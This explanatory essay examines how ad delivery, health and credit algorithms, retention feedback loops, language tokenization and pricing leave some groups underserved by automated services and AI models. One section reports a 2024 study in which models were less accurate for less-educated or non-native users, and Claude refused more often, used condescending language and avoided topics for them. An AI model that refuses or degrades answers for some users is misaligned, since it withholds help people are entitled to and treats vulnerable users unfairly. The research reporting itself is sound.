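Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a state agency that used Google ads to promote advice and grants for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. It ran two campaigns in 2024 with the same ads, search terms and average daily budget, but told Google to maximize clicks in one and useful visits to its website in the other. Among users whose gender Google had inferred, the ads were shown to men 55 percent of the time in the first campaign and 48.6 percent in the second. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, which may be why the software showed them the ads more. The choice of objective could have changed who heard about the grants, but Google's bidding is too opaque to confirm this.

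The agency then tried separate campaigns for men and women. In the version that maximized clicks, it spent almost the same amount on each, but men still got 52 percent of the showings because women cost more to reach. Separate campaigns also cost more overall.

They also left out everyone whose gender Google could not infer. These users tend to have a small online footprint, which is more common among poorer people, and Google does not let advertisers target them as a separate group. When the agency added them back, costs fell, but men received 54.7 percent of the showings in the clicks campaign, too close to the original 55 percent to count as a clear improvement. An agency with a limited budget may have to choose between reaching women equally and reaching people whose gender Google cannot infer.

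Imana and colleagues also found that separate budgets for each group reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. But American advertisers generally cannot use this method in ads for jobs, housing or credit. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run their careers ad separately for men and women, Facebook rejected it because its anti-discrimination rules barred job-related ads from excluding either gender.

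European authorities have put more responsibility on the platform. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook had reinforced gender stereotypes by showing ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, Dotto reported for CNN. The institute said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. In October 2025 France's rights watchdog ruled that Facebook's delivery of job ads was indirect discrimination based on sex, but Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

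### Choosing patients by what they cost

Organizations that want to help people can also overlook them by predicting the wrong quantity. American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

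The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees doctors regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. If the program invites everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it leaves out the second patient, even though the software predicted both costs correctly.

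Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also worked with the software's manufacturer to make the software predict a combination of cost and health instead of cost alone. This change reduced the excess of chronic illness in Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 percent.

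The health system already had records on these patients and a program that could help them, so changing what its algorithm predicted fixed much of the problem. The algorithm had been predicting cost, which was a poor substitute for which patients needed help. A lender that seeks profit has less reason to make a similar change, because it may really want to know which customers will bring in the most money.

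### Why people who get no offer leave so little trace

When an American lender refuses an applicant, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles that person to the specific reasons, either in the notice of refusal or on request. Regulation B generally gives the lender 30 days to send the notice. The applicant can use the reasons to find an error or learn what to change. A lender doesn't have to give reasons to someone it never approached. Comparing approval rates between neighborhoods won't reveal who was left out either, because a lender can send ten times as many offers to one neighborhood as to another and still approve the same share of applicants in both.

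Prescreened mail leaves some evidence, because Regulation B requires lenders to keep their selection criteria for 25 months. Online auctions are harder to examine. Meta doesn't tell advertisers what it bid for each user, so even the advertiser may not know which people it lost to a higher bidder. Lambrecht and Tucker used suggested bids available in 2016 to help explain their result, but Facebook later changed its reporting, and the same data is now harder to collect.

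### The rule against discouraging applicants

One part of American credit law covers people who have not yet applied for credit. Since 1975, Regulation B has prohibited lenders from making statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on grounds such as sex, from applying. It has also covered race and other protected characteristics since 1977. The official commentary extended the prohibition to "acts or practices", and regulators relied on the commentary in redlining cases against lenders that avoided certain neighborhoods. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the rule.

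In April 2026, the CFPB narrowed its ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Under its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), only words and images can count as discouragement. A lender's decisions about where to open branches, advertise or hold events no longer count, even if some people find them discouraging. Encouraging one group to apply cannot count as discouraging people outside that group. The lender must also have known, or had reason to know, that its statement would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic.

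The CFPB argued that the old rule had made lenders wary of lawful speech and ordinary business decisions, and industry groups agreed. Consumer advocates and state attorneys general replied that the bureau had no evidence of this and that lenders could now avoid whole communities without saying anything discriminatory. One commenter pointed out that the change gives a lender that wants to discriminate a reason to prevent applications, because doing so would keep denials out of the federal mortgage data.

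The new version took effect on July 21, 2026, and remains in force while two lawsuits proceed. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May, challenging these changes and the rule's position on disparate impact. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

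If the courts restore the old rule, regulators could again treat a lender's choice of where to advertise as evidence of discouragement. But the rule covers only discouragement based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or income from public assistance. A lender could still decide not to contact people because it expects too few responses to cover the cost of the mailing.

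## When badly served users leave and the model stops learning about them

People who sign up for a service can still end up without it if it works so badly for them that they give up. Many companies train their software on their users' activity, so when members of a group leave, the next version is trained on less data about that group and may serve it even worse.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) describes this loop using the example of speech recognition. Developers usually train a speech recognizer to make as few errors as possible on average. People with an uncommon accent have little effect on the average, so the software can do badly on their speech and still score well overall. Some of them stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer recordings of their accent, makes more mistakes with it, and drives more of them away.

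### How a small difference in retention adds up

*Retention* is the share of users who keep using a service from one period to the next. Hashimoto and colleagues calculate the size of each group with one rule:

next users = current users × retention + new arrivals

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups sign up for a service every month, and each month the service keeps 90 percent of its users in the first group and 80 percent in the second. Each group stops growing when as many people leave as join. The first group levels off at 10,000 users, because 10 percent of 10,000 is 1,000. The second levels off at 5,000, half as many, even though the same number of people sign up.

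| Retention | Users a group settles at, with 1,000 arrivals per round |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 80% | 5,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 |
| 95% | 20,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 |

The loop begins when the company retrains its model on these users. Two-thirds of the data now come from the first group, so the new model may suit that group better and the other group worse. If retention moves to 95 percent for the first group and 75 percent for the other, the groups settle at 20,000 and 4,000 users.

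The company's total has meanwhile risen from 15,000 to 24,000 users. If it had kept 85 percent of both groups, it would have about 13,300. Each extra percentage point of retention adds more users when retention is already high, so a company that wants as many users as possible can gain by improving the service for one group at the other's expense. It has less reason to do so if a better model would help both groups.

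Average accuracy, the usual measure of quality, can improve too. Suppose retention equals accuracy, so the model is right 90 percent of the time for one group and 80 percent for the other. With equal numbers of users, its average accuracy is 85 percent. Once the groups have settled at 10,000 and 5,000 users, the average is 86.7 percent, although the model hasn't changed. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) proved a general version of this result in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*. If a company never updates its model, and the groups it serves well grow at the expense of the others, overall accuracy cannot fall.

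### How two equal groups drift apart

Even a group that doesn't start out small can end up badly served. Hashimoto and colleagues ran a simulation with two groups of 1,000 users each and added 1,000 new users to each group in every round. As before, the share of users who stayed equaled the model's accuracy for their group. A single simple model served both groups. One version of it worked well for everyone, but the best version for either group was right only half the time for the other.

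At first the model was about equally accurate for both groups. Then chance errors made one group slightly smaller, and each retraining favored the other group a little more. In most runs, the model's accuracy for the smaller group fell quickly after about 300 rounds. By round 500, hardly any of the data came from that group.

New members were still arriving, so the group had not disappeared. With 50 percent retention, it would settle at about 2,000 users. But the other group was losing almost nobody and could keep growing by up to 1,000 users a round. Once that group passed 100,000 users, the smaller group would supply less than 2 percent of the data.

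Hashimoto and colleagues also worked out when an even split between two groups of users is unstable, meaning that a small imbalance grows. This happens if improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other and users react strongly enough to errors.

Their simplest example is a program that has to choose one number for everyone. One group needs +1, the other needs −1, and each person's error is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the one they need. The program minimizes the average error by choosing the average of what its users need. With equal groups it chooses 0, and everyone has an error of 1. If the +1 group grows to 51 percent, the program chooses 0.02, and the error falls to 0.96 for that group and rises to 1.04 for the other.

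In the example, retention is *e* raised to the power of minus the error, or about 37 percent when the error is 1. The small change in errors moves retention to 38.3 percent for the larger group and 35.3 percent for the smaller one. After the next arrivals, the larger group has 51.1 percent of users. For as long as the gap between the groups is small, each round multiplies it by

retention + 2 × sensitivity

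where sensitivity is how much retention falls for each extra unit of error. Here both are about 0.37, so the gap grows by about 10 percent a round. If retention were 0.5 and sensitivity only 0.1, the gap would shrink by 30 percent a round, because the equal numbers of new arrivals would restore the balance faster than errors upset it.

Real models often face a less stark choice. A program that can tell the two groups apart could give each its own number. *Stay or Stray* (2026) shows mathematically that a recommendation system can keep both groups of users if the groups are different enough to tell apart. Data from one group can also help a model serve another. Saig and Rosenfeld trained an image recognition model on ordinary photographs and their mirror images, treating them as two groups. It was 93.5 percent accurate with an even mix and 92.6 percent when one group had taken over. In their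 theory, a company that always finds the best possible model ends up with a single group in every stable outcome, but training on limited data with ordinary methods can allow several groups to remain.

### When fairness rules speed up the loss

In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) used the same update rule to study what happens when a company has to treat groups alike. Their model lets the company set a separate cut-off score for each group. Without a fairness rule, each group gets the cut-off that produces the fewest errors for its own members, however small the group is.

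Many fairness rules, such as using one cut-off for everyone or approving the same share of each group, prevent the company from setting each group's cut-off independently. The company then has to compromise, and minimizing total errors favors the larger group. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, if a group's share of users starts to shrink under one of these rules, it keeps shrinking until it settles at a lower level. In their simulations, a group could end up as a small minority even if more of its members were signing up.

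A rule that equalized error rates avoided this, because people in the model left when they experienced errors, so both groups lost members at the same rate. In general, a rule protects a group's share only if it equalizes whatever makes people stay. If people stay because a lender approves them, the rule has to equalize approvals. That rule was also the most expensive for the lender in Hardt, Price and Srebro's calculation.

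Equal error rates do not guarantee better service, either. In the earlier example, the company could comply by letting retention in the first group fall from 90 to 80 percent. Both groups would then settle at 5,000 users, and the second group would gain nothing. The evidence for all of these effects comes from mathematics, invented data, and one real dataset on incomes, to which Zhang and colleagues added their own assumptions about who leaves.

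### Training for the worst-off group

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed training the model to minimize the error of the worst-off plausible group instead of the average error. The method does not require group labels, because companies often don't know which users have which accent. The developer chooses how small a group to protect, for example 20 percent of users. That choice limits how much more weight some users can get than others, and the method looks for the model with the lowest error under the worst weighting within that limit.

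The training ignores errors below a threshold and counts larger ones by the square of the amount over it. An error three units over the threshold counts nine times as much as an error one unit over.

Suppose a program chooses one number for all its users, and 90 percent of them need −1 while 10 percent need +1.

| Objective | Number chosen | Error, large group | Error, small group | Average error |
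| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| Worst-off group's error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The small group's error falls by more than two-thirds, but the average error nearly triples. The trade-off is less severe when a model can suit both groups reasonably well. In the two-group simulation, training for the worst-off group kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80 percent, and at 75 percent even when that group supplied only 1 percent of the data.

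The researchers also tested the method on people, using an autocomplete program that suggests the next word. They trained versions of it on 366,361 tweets, with different mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English. Then they paid 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to retype ten tweets with the program's help and say whether they would keep using it.

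Among people who retyped the African-American English tweets, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70 to 85 percent. Under the update rule, this higher retention would double the number of users from about 3,300 to 6,700 for every 1,000 arrivals. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly among people who retyped the other tweets.

The experiment measured only one session. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the long-run effects because a live trial would have been too expensive. Participants typed assigned tweets, which may not have matched how they write, and only said whether they would keep using the program. Their comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so some of the improvement may have come from a mismatch between the usual training objective and what people wanted.

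The method also cannot easily distinguish a neglected minority from bad data. Spam, mislabeled examples and deliberate sabotage produce large errors too, so the method gives them extra weight. The group it protects may not correspond to any real community, so Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions.

### Why refused borrowers cannot correct a lender's mistake

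A lender can lose information about a group even if its members keep applying, because it learns whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, since the outcome, or label, is available only for the people the lender selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a lender that publishes a scoring model, sees an applicant's record, calculates a score, and observes repayment only if the score reaches the threshold. When the lender trains its next model on those repayments, the people it refused are missing from the data.

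As a result, a lender's mistakes about safe borrowers can last much longer than its mistakes about risky ones. Suppose a lender tests a new group of applicants with 50 loans. The group's true default risk is 5 percent, so at the prices in the first example, each loan would earn $30 on average. But about one time in ten, five or more of the 50 borrowers will default by chance. The lender would then estimate the risk at 10 percent or more, above its 8 percent limit, and stop lending to the group. It would never collect the data that could correct the estimate. If the first 50 loans instead made a risky group look safe, the lender would keep lending and discover the mistake from later defaults.

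Records from LendingClub, an online lender, show how little a company can learn about the people it turns away. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications that LendingClub either funded or rejected in 2012. The company rejected 337,277 of them and funded 53,367, and 8,644 of those loans, about 16 percent, defaulted. The records alone can't establish what the default rate would have been if LendingClub had funded every application. It could have been anywhere from 2 percent, if everyone rejected would have repaid, to 89 percent, if none of them would have. Neither extreme is realistic, but narrowing the range requires assumptions about how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

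Lenders can try to guess how rejected applicants would have behaved, which is called reject inference. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some experts think the practice can improve a model moderately, while others attribute any benefit to chance. The guesses may also just repeat the lender's earlier decisions. *AI-BAAM* (2025) trained a credit model on approved small businesses in Malaysia and applied it to 264 rejected ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk. These ratings agree with the original rejections, but none of the 264 businesses had a repayment record that could show whether the ratings or the rejections were right.

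The missing data also affects checks for discrimination. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender that compares error rates only among the people it approved cannot see disparities among those it rejected. Approving some applicants at random would provide part of the missing data, but the lender would lose money on some of those loans.

Scores can also affect whether people repay. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) compared people on either side of a 14-day cut-off that affects how many credit inquiries count against them. One more counted inquiry lowered a person's score by five points on average. This made no difference to defaults among people with clean records, but it raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people who already had serious problems on their records. For this group, at least 13 percent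 of the relationship between scores and defaults was self-fulfilling.

Self-fulfilling defaults, which happen when a low score itself causes a person to default, are a different loop from selective labels, and researchers have measured them in real lending. Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company would want to limit these defaults if it aimed for accurate forecasts, but not if it aimed only to separate people who default from people who don't, because every default that a low score causes makes the score look better.

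### What happens in real services

Evidence for the full retention loop still comes mainly from theory and simulation, but evidence from real products supports some of its steps, including unequal quality. In tests of voice agents from three companies, *τ-Voice* (2026) found that accents lowered task completion rates by an average of 10 percentage points, from 1 point for Google to 18 for xAI.

There is also some evidence that people leave. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects in four places. Asked how they cope when voice technology fails to recognize their speech, 82.8 percent said they repeat themselves and 49.8 percent said they stop using it. The share who said they stop was 36.1 percent on the Gulf Coast and 80 percent in Tucson, where most participants were Native American, but only 25 people took part in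 Tucson.

The survey had no comparison group of people with mainstream accents, who may also give up when the software fails. All participants described themselves as regular users of voice technology, so some may have stopped only temporarily, and the survey would have missed anyone who had given it up completely.

The best evidence on chatbots concerns refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversation logs from 15 language models to compare nearly identical requests that the same model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. In seven of the 13 comparisons with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made the user about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The study covers only English conversations and measures only whether people continued the same conversation, so it doesn't show whether they abandoned the service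 or whether some groups were more likely to leave.

Ordinary changes in quality may have little effect on retention. *SERM* (2026) reports a live test in which a better search model raised 14-day retention by 0.0359 percent. If users react this weakly to quality, new arrivals could easily outweigh the effect of a small imbalance. But the test measured a modest improvement across all users, and people who find a product almost unusable may react much more strongly.

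The least studied step is whether a group's departure makes the next model worse for that group. A researcher would need to know who left and why, and then compare successive models. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, explains that even the simpler link between a model's quality and how much people use it is hard to establish. New models often launch with advertising and press coverage, and companies are reluctant to keep some users on an old version for comparison. Tribbia, who works at Google, proposes a method for dealing with these problems but tested it only on simulated users.

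A company may not notice from its own data that it serves some users badly. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains, once non-native speakers have left a speech recognition service, the new recordings come only from native speakers. If the company also tests its software on those recordings, the results will look good.

A company can avoid this loop by collecting data from people who don't use its product, much as Boston sent employees to look for potholes that Street Bump had missed. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5 percent of respondents said they would provide voice samples to improve the software, though one participant who was willing to help also wanted to be paid. About 63 percent said they would pay for a service that understood their dialect better. Some of the people who leave could therefore be profitable customers, but a company that studies only its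 remaining users can't find this out.

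## Who is served less well by general-purpose AI, and why

An outsider can learn some of what a company's own records don't show by comparing its users with the whole population. Microsoft regularly does this for general-purpose AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Microsoft collects anonymous usage data, adjusts them for each country's access to devices and the internet, and then estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used an AI tool.

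The table compares the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) with the Global South. The first three rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's later figures.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap, percentage points | North divided by South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
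| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' rates of use has barely changed, because use grew by roughly a quarter in both.

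The figures also don't measure how well AI serves its users. Someone who tried a chatbot once and got a useless answer counts as much as someone who relies on it every day. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft has little data.

Low use does not always mean exclusion. Most Americans can open a free chatbot on their phones, yet only 33.0 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the second quarter of 2026, which put the country 21st in the world. In France, where average incomes are lower, the share was close to 50 percent. Many Americans who don't use AI probably don't want it.

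Across the world, though, use rises with income. In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the population, and Canada's was 2.9 times. The ratio was 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. In the same data, a country with 1 percent more economic output per person used Claude about 0.7 percent more. If that relationship holds over a wider range, a country twice as rich uses it about 60 percent more.

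A country's high total use can hide low use per person. India was among the five countries with the most Claude use in Anthropic's January 2026 report, but a few months earlier its use per person had been about a quarter of the expected level. The report also found that use was becoming more even across American states and could be equal within two to five years if the trend continued, but it found no such trend between countries.

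### How much of the gap is a missing connection

Income is related to so many other things that its correlation with AI use can't show why people in poorer countries use AI less. By Microsoft's figures, 65.7 percent of people in the Global South use the internet, compared with 90.1 percent in the Global North. Dividing the share who use AI by the share who are online gives about 23 percent in the South and 31 percent in the North, which lowers the ratio of North to South from 1.8 to 1.3. This calculation is rough because the AI figures cover only people of working age, but it suggests that about half of the relative gap comes from people not being online.

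An AI company can't serve people who have no internet connection, even if it wants to, though a phone or cable company may have left them out because connecting them would be unprofitable. Electricity and digital skills are also scarcer in the Global South. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics they need to use AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak data, management and institutions as obstacles.

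Part of the gap in AI use remains among people who are online, and language may help explain it. Microsoft found that AI use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

### What changes with the language of a question

AI models learn mainly from text, so they tend to work best in languages with a lot of it. Developers often measure this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and with translations of it. According to Microsoft, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered 70 percent correctly in English and about 50 percent in Japanese. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 89 percent in English and 80 percent in Japanese. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese (87 percent) than in English (85 percent).

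Use of AI in Japan rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. In South Korea, ChatGPT use surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. This is the reverse of the retention loop described in the previous section, as better service brings in more people. Better language skills may not explain all of the growth, since new image tools and national AI policies arrived in the same period.

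Japan and South Korea are also rich countries whose languages have plenty of text. GPT-5 did worse in some languages without those advantages. In OpenAI's own test results, published in August 2025, the model scored around 90 percent on MMLU in most of the languages tested, but 88 percent in Swahili and 81 percent in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. It made almost twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in French. Translated test questions also miss some problems, such as stilted writing or ignorance of local law.

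An AI service can be slower and more expensive in some languages than in others, even if its answers are equally good. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary from the character combinations that occur most often in a large sample. If most of the sample is in English, common English words get one token each, while words in other languages are split into several tokens.

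The question "Where is the water?" is "पानी कहाँ है?" in Hindi. Suppose a model's vocabulary includes every English word in this question but only single characters for Hindi. The English version takes five tokens, four for the words and one for the question mark. The Hindi version takes 13, one for each character, counting vowel signs, spaces and the question mark. Suppose also that the model writes 50 tokens a second and that a million tokens cost $10.

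| | English | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 5 | 13 |
| Time to write the sentence | 0.10 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| Cost of writing it a million times | $50 | $130 |
| Times it fits into a limit of 10,000 tokens | 2,000 | 769 |

Someone who builds a Hindi homework app on this model pays 2.6 times as much for the same sentences. A person with a flat monthly subscription doesn't pay more, but waits longer and may reach a usage limit sooner. The AI company covers the extra computing cost, so it makes less profit on that subscriber.

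*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The difference has since shrunk for some large languages. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting under its old and new vocabularies. The count fell from 90 to 31 for Hindi and from 27 to 24 for English, which reduced the ratio of Hindi to English tokens from 3.3 to 1.3.

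This improvement came from a different vocabulary and did not require Hindi speakers to become richer or write more text. The new vocabulary also lowered the cost of serving them, so a profit-seeking company has a reason to make this kind of change, at least for languages with enough users to justify the work.

### Worse answers for people with less schooling

Two people can also get different answers to the same question in the same language. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3-8B. Each model was given a short description of an imaginary user, followed by a multiple-choice question. The descriptions varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The study used 817 questions about common misconceptions and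 1,000 from science exams, and compared the models' answers with those they gave without a description.

On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native English speakers. The differences were smaller on the science questions, where GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users who had both little education and weak English.

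Country mattered less for highly educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same for those from Iran, China and the United States, but Claude did significantly worse for those from Iran.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11 percent of the time when the user was described as a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.61 percent when it had no description of the user. Neither of the other models refused these users more often than it did with no description. The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of them. In some refusals, Claude told users that the subject was outside their experience. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude also avoided topics including nuclear power, anatomy and women's health.

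Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this result may come from the part of training in which people rate a model's answers. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model can learn to give such answers to users who seem uneducated. The refusals may come from training a model to avoid misinforming people. Neither cost nor missing data can explain the result, since a correct answer to a multiple-choice question costs about the same whoever asks it, and the model gave the right answer to other people. Treating users differently in this way is bias in the sense of the first section, though a person who gets no answer is also excluded.

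The experiment was artificial. Few people introduce themselves before asking a question, and an AI model wrote many of the descriptions, which exaggerated some traits. But assistants can now remember details from earlier conversations, so they may know a user's background without an introduction. All the questions were in English. The models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the figures don't show the error rates of assistants in late 2026. Finding out whether those assistants treat people more equally would take a new test.

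Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) estimated how many years of education a person would need to understand users' messages and Claude's replies. The replies needed about one year more on average. Some of this may be a difference in style, because people often type short, informal messages and Claude replies in polished prose. An extra year is unlikely to trouble a graduate, but it could make the replies harder to use for someone who reads with difficulty.

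### Free users, limits and cheaper models

Several commercial decisions could widen these gaps, and the most visible is what to give people who don't pay. A $20 monthly subscription takes 0.4 percent of a $5,000 monthly income and 10 percent of a $200 monthly income. If the price is the same everywhere, a paid tier will tend to divide users by country as well as by wealth.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its published rules let free users send ten messages every five hours. After that, a smaller "mini" model answered until the limit reset. Profit explains this rule well, since each answer uses computing power and free users pay no subscription to cover the cost.

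It is harder to tell whether a company makes its free version worse than it needs to be, as the seller in the earlier example did to protect a premium product. The smaller model costs less to run, so a company could choose it either to control costs or to push people to upgrade. An outsider would have to find a restriction that saves the company little or nothing to tell these motives apart.

Routing, in which software chooses a model for each question, can also improve what free users get. GPT-5 came with a router that sent some difficult questions to a slower "reasoning" model. In the month of its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent. Among subscribers to the paid Plus plan, the share had risen from 7 to 24 percent, so they were still more than three times as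 likely as free users to use one.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had turned this router off for free users, who would get a faster model unless they asked for the slower one. Long waits had apparently put some people off, which may explain part of the change, but the faster model also costs less to run.

Anthropic's figures show a similar division between products. Opus, a line of its most capable models, handled 54 percent of sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, but only 10 percent of ordinary chats and sessions in Cowork, its tool for office tasks. Anthropic also matched work conversations to the occupations whose workers normally do such tasks. Those matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third.

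Higher-paid work uses more tokens partly because it more often involves long outputs such as apps. Such differences in output explain about 44 percent of the relationship between wages and tokens. People doing higher-paid work also sent more messages per conversation. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from demand, and it doesn't show that Anthropic rations computing power by income. However, people who cannot afford a higher limit may never attempt the larger tasks.

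Charging by use gives companies a stronger commercial reason to favor heavy users. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that charging for use on top of subscriptions raises average revenue per user, as Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Nadella was talking about business customers, and a company can seek more revenue from them without cutting service to anyone else. But a developer with limited computing power has to decide who gets it, and heavier use brings in more revenue from customers who pay per token but not from subscribers on a flat plan.

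### What a user is worth to advertisers

Advertising can pay for service to people who will never buy a subscription, but advertisers pay much more to reach some users than others. Meta reported that in the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada, $5.52 in Asia and the Pacific, and $4.50 in the countries it groups as "Rest of World".

Facebook can serve all of these people because showing another page costs it very little. An AI assistant costs more to run. If its maker earned as much per user as Facebook did but spent $8 per user each quarter on computing, it would make about $60 on each user in the United States or Canada and lose about $2.50 on each user in Asia. The company could then stop serving Asia, or give users there a smaller model or a lower usage limit.

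In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, starting with adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. Advertisers pay well to reach Americans, but the United States is also OpenAI's home market and an obvious place for a first test. Neither the announcement nor Meta's figures show that anyone gets worse answers because advertisers value them less. Companies have a profit motive to give such users worse answers, but whether they do is unknown.

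### Which languages get better

Developers could also be choosing which languages to improve based on profit. They publish test scores by language, but these do not show how much they spend on each one or why. The scores can still help to show whether a language is served less well because it is unprofitable or because it has too little text, since some languages have a great deal of text but are spoken by many poor people.

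GPT-5 scored about 90 percent in Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian and German, even though German speakers have much higher incomes on average than speakers of the other three. It did worse in Swahili and Yoruba, which have much less text online. A shortage of data therefore seems to explain the accuracy gap better than the income of individual speakers does. The comparison is imperfect because India and Indonesia are large enough to be valuable markets even if each user brings in little revenue.

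Scarce data and low expected profit overlap as explanations for poor service, because data can be scarce when no one has paid to collect it. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, but Iceland's government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's use of the language, and about 40 volunteers helped to train the model. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers. A company could hire people to write and correct Yoruba text, but whether it does depends partly on how much it expects to earn.

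Some gaps have legal or security causes. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have kept China and Russia off their lists of supported countries. This isn't exclusion for profit by the test in the first section, because more profitable customers alone would not lead the companies to open there. People in both countries can still use assistants from other developers.

### When every company uses the same model

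Someone who gets poor service from one assistant can normally try another. This helps less if both assistants, or the bank and the clinic that person calls, rely on the same model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Picking on the Same Person*.

Suppose three employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10 percent of suitable applicants. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject a suitable applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the employers all use the same model in the same way, it rejects the same people for all three, so 100 in 1,000 suitable applicants are rejected everywhere they apply.

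| | Independent models | One shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable applicants each employer rejects, per 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants all three reject, per 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find the same 10 percent error rate in both cases. Bommasani and colleagues therefore divide the number of people whom every system fails by the number expected if the systems' mistakes were independent. This ratio is 100 in the example.

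In one set of experiments, systems that shared training data failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems that developers had adapted from the same general-purpose model to different tasks, because the method of adaptation made a large difference. Companies that build on the same model may therefore fail different people if they adapt it differently.

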